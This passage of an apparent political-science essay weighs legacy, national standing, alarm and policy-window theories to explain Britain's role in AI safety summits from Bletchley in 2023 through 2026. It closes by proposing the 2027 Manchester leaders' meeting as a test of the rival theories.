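Unlike Sunak, Burnham had been in office for only a few months and did not have to face a general election until 2029, so he was not hurrying to leave a legacy before voters removed him. Evidently, a British prime minister can seek global leadership on AI safety without expecting to lose office soon. Sunak's desire for a legacy is therefore less necessary to explain the Bletchley summit, though it could still have motivated him.

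Britain's wish for standing does not explain the record on its own either. Britain was about as interested in influence in February 2025, when its most visible act at the Paris summit was refusing to sign the declaration. The prime ministers who took the initiative did so when frontier AI was causing alarm in government. Burnham took office in the same month as the break-ins, so we cannot know how Starmer would have responded to them. Even so, alarm and a wish for standing together explain Britain's actions in 2023, 2025 and 2026 better than either does alone.

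The comparison is weaker than it looks because the events of 2026 were not independent of those of 2023. Burnham could rely on the institute Sunak had founded, its relations with the laboratories and the precedent of Bletchley. Without Sunak's summit, Burnham might have had no letter to read to MPs. Britain also got the 2027 G20 presidency for reasons unrelated to AI. This fits Kingdon's theory, since the presidency was a predictable window and people inside government had a solution ready.

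Later events say still less about motives. Suppose the institute had an 80 per cent chance of surviving a change of government if Sunak founded it out of fear of AI, and a 60 per cent chance if he wanted the reputation. The second figure is high because Labour had its own reasons to keep it. Its survival then favours fear by

0.8 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.3

which would barely move anyone. A project begun for selfish reasons can last because it turns out to be useful, and a sincere one can collapse because an election in another country goes the wrong way. The drift in Paris shows that Bletchley's scope depended heavily on who was hosting. That makes it more plausible that British choices determined the scope in 2023, but does not identify the adviser or the argument behind them.

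The later summits contradicted both the prediction that the change would be abandoned after Sunak left office and the prediction that governments would lastingly agree to put frontier risk first. Cooperation weakened in Paris, as realists would expect, but they would not have expected its recovery in 2026. Kingdon's idea of a closed policy window fits the record from Seoul to New Delhi, but his theory also allows for a new window in 2026, so the record was unlikely to contradict it.

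The leaders' meeting in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027 offers a better test, because followers of each theory can make their predictions in advance. If bargaining power decides such texts, as Krasner argued, the compact should lose its independent checks or Washington should refuse to sign. If the danger is driving governments to cooperate, the checks should survive in some form and Chinese developers should accept them too. If prime ministers mainly want to be seen hosting, Burnham should settle for any text that both Trump and Xi will sign, even if little is left in it.
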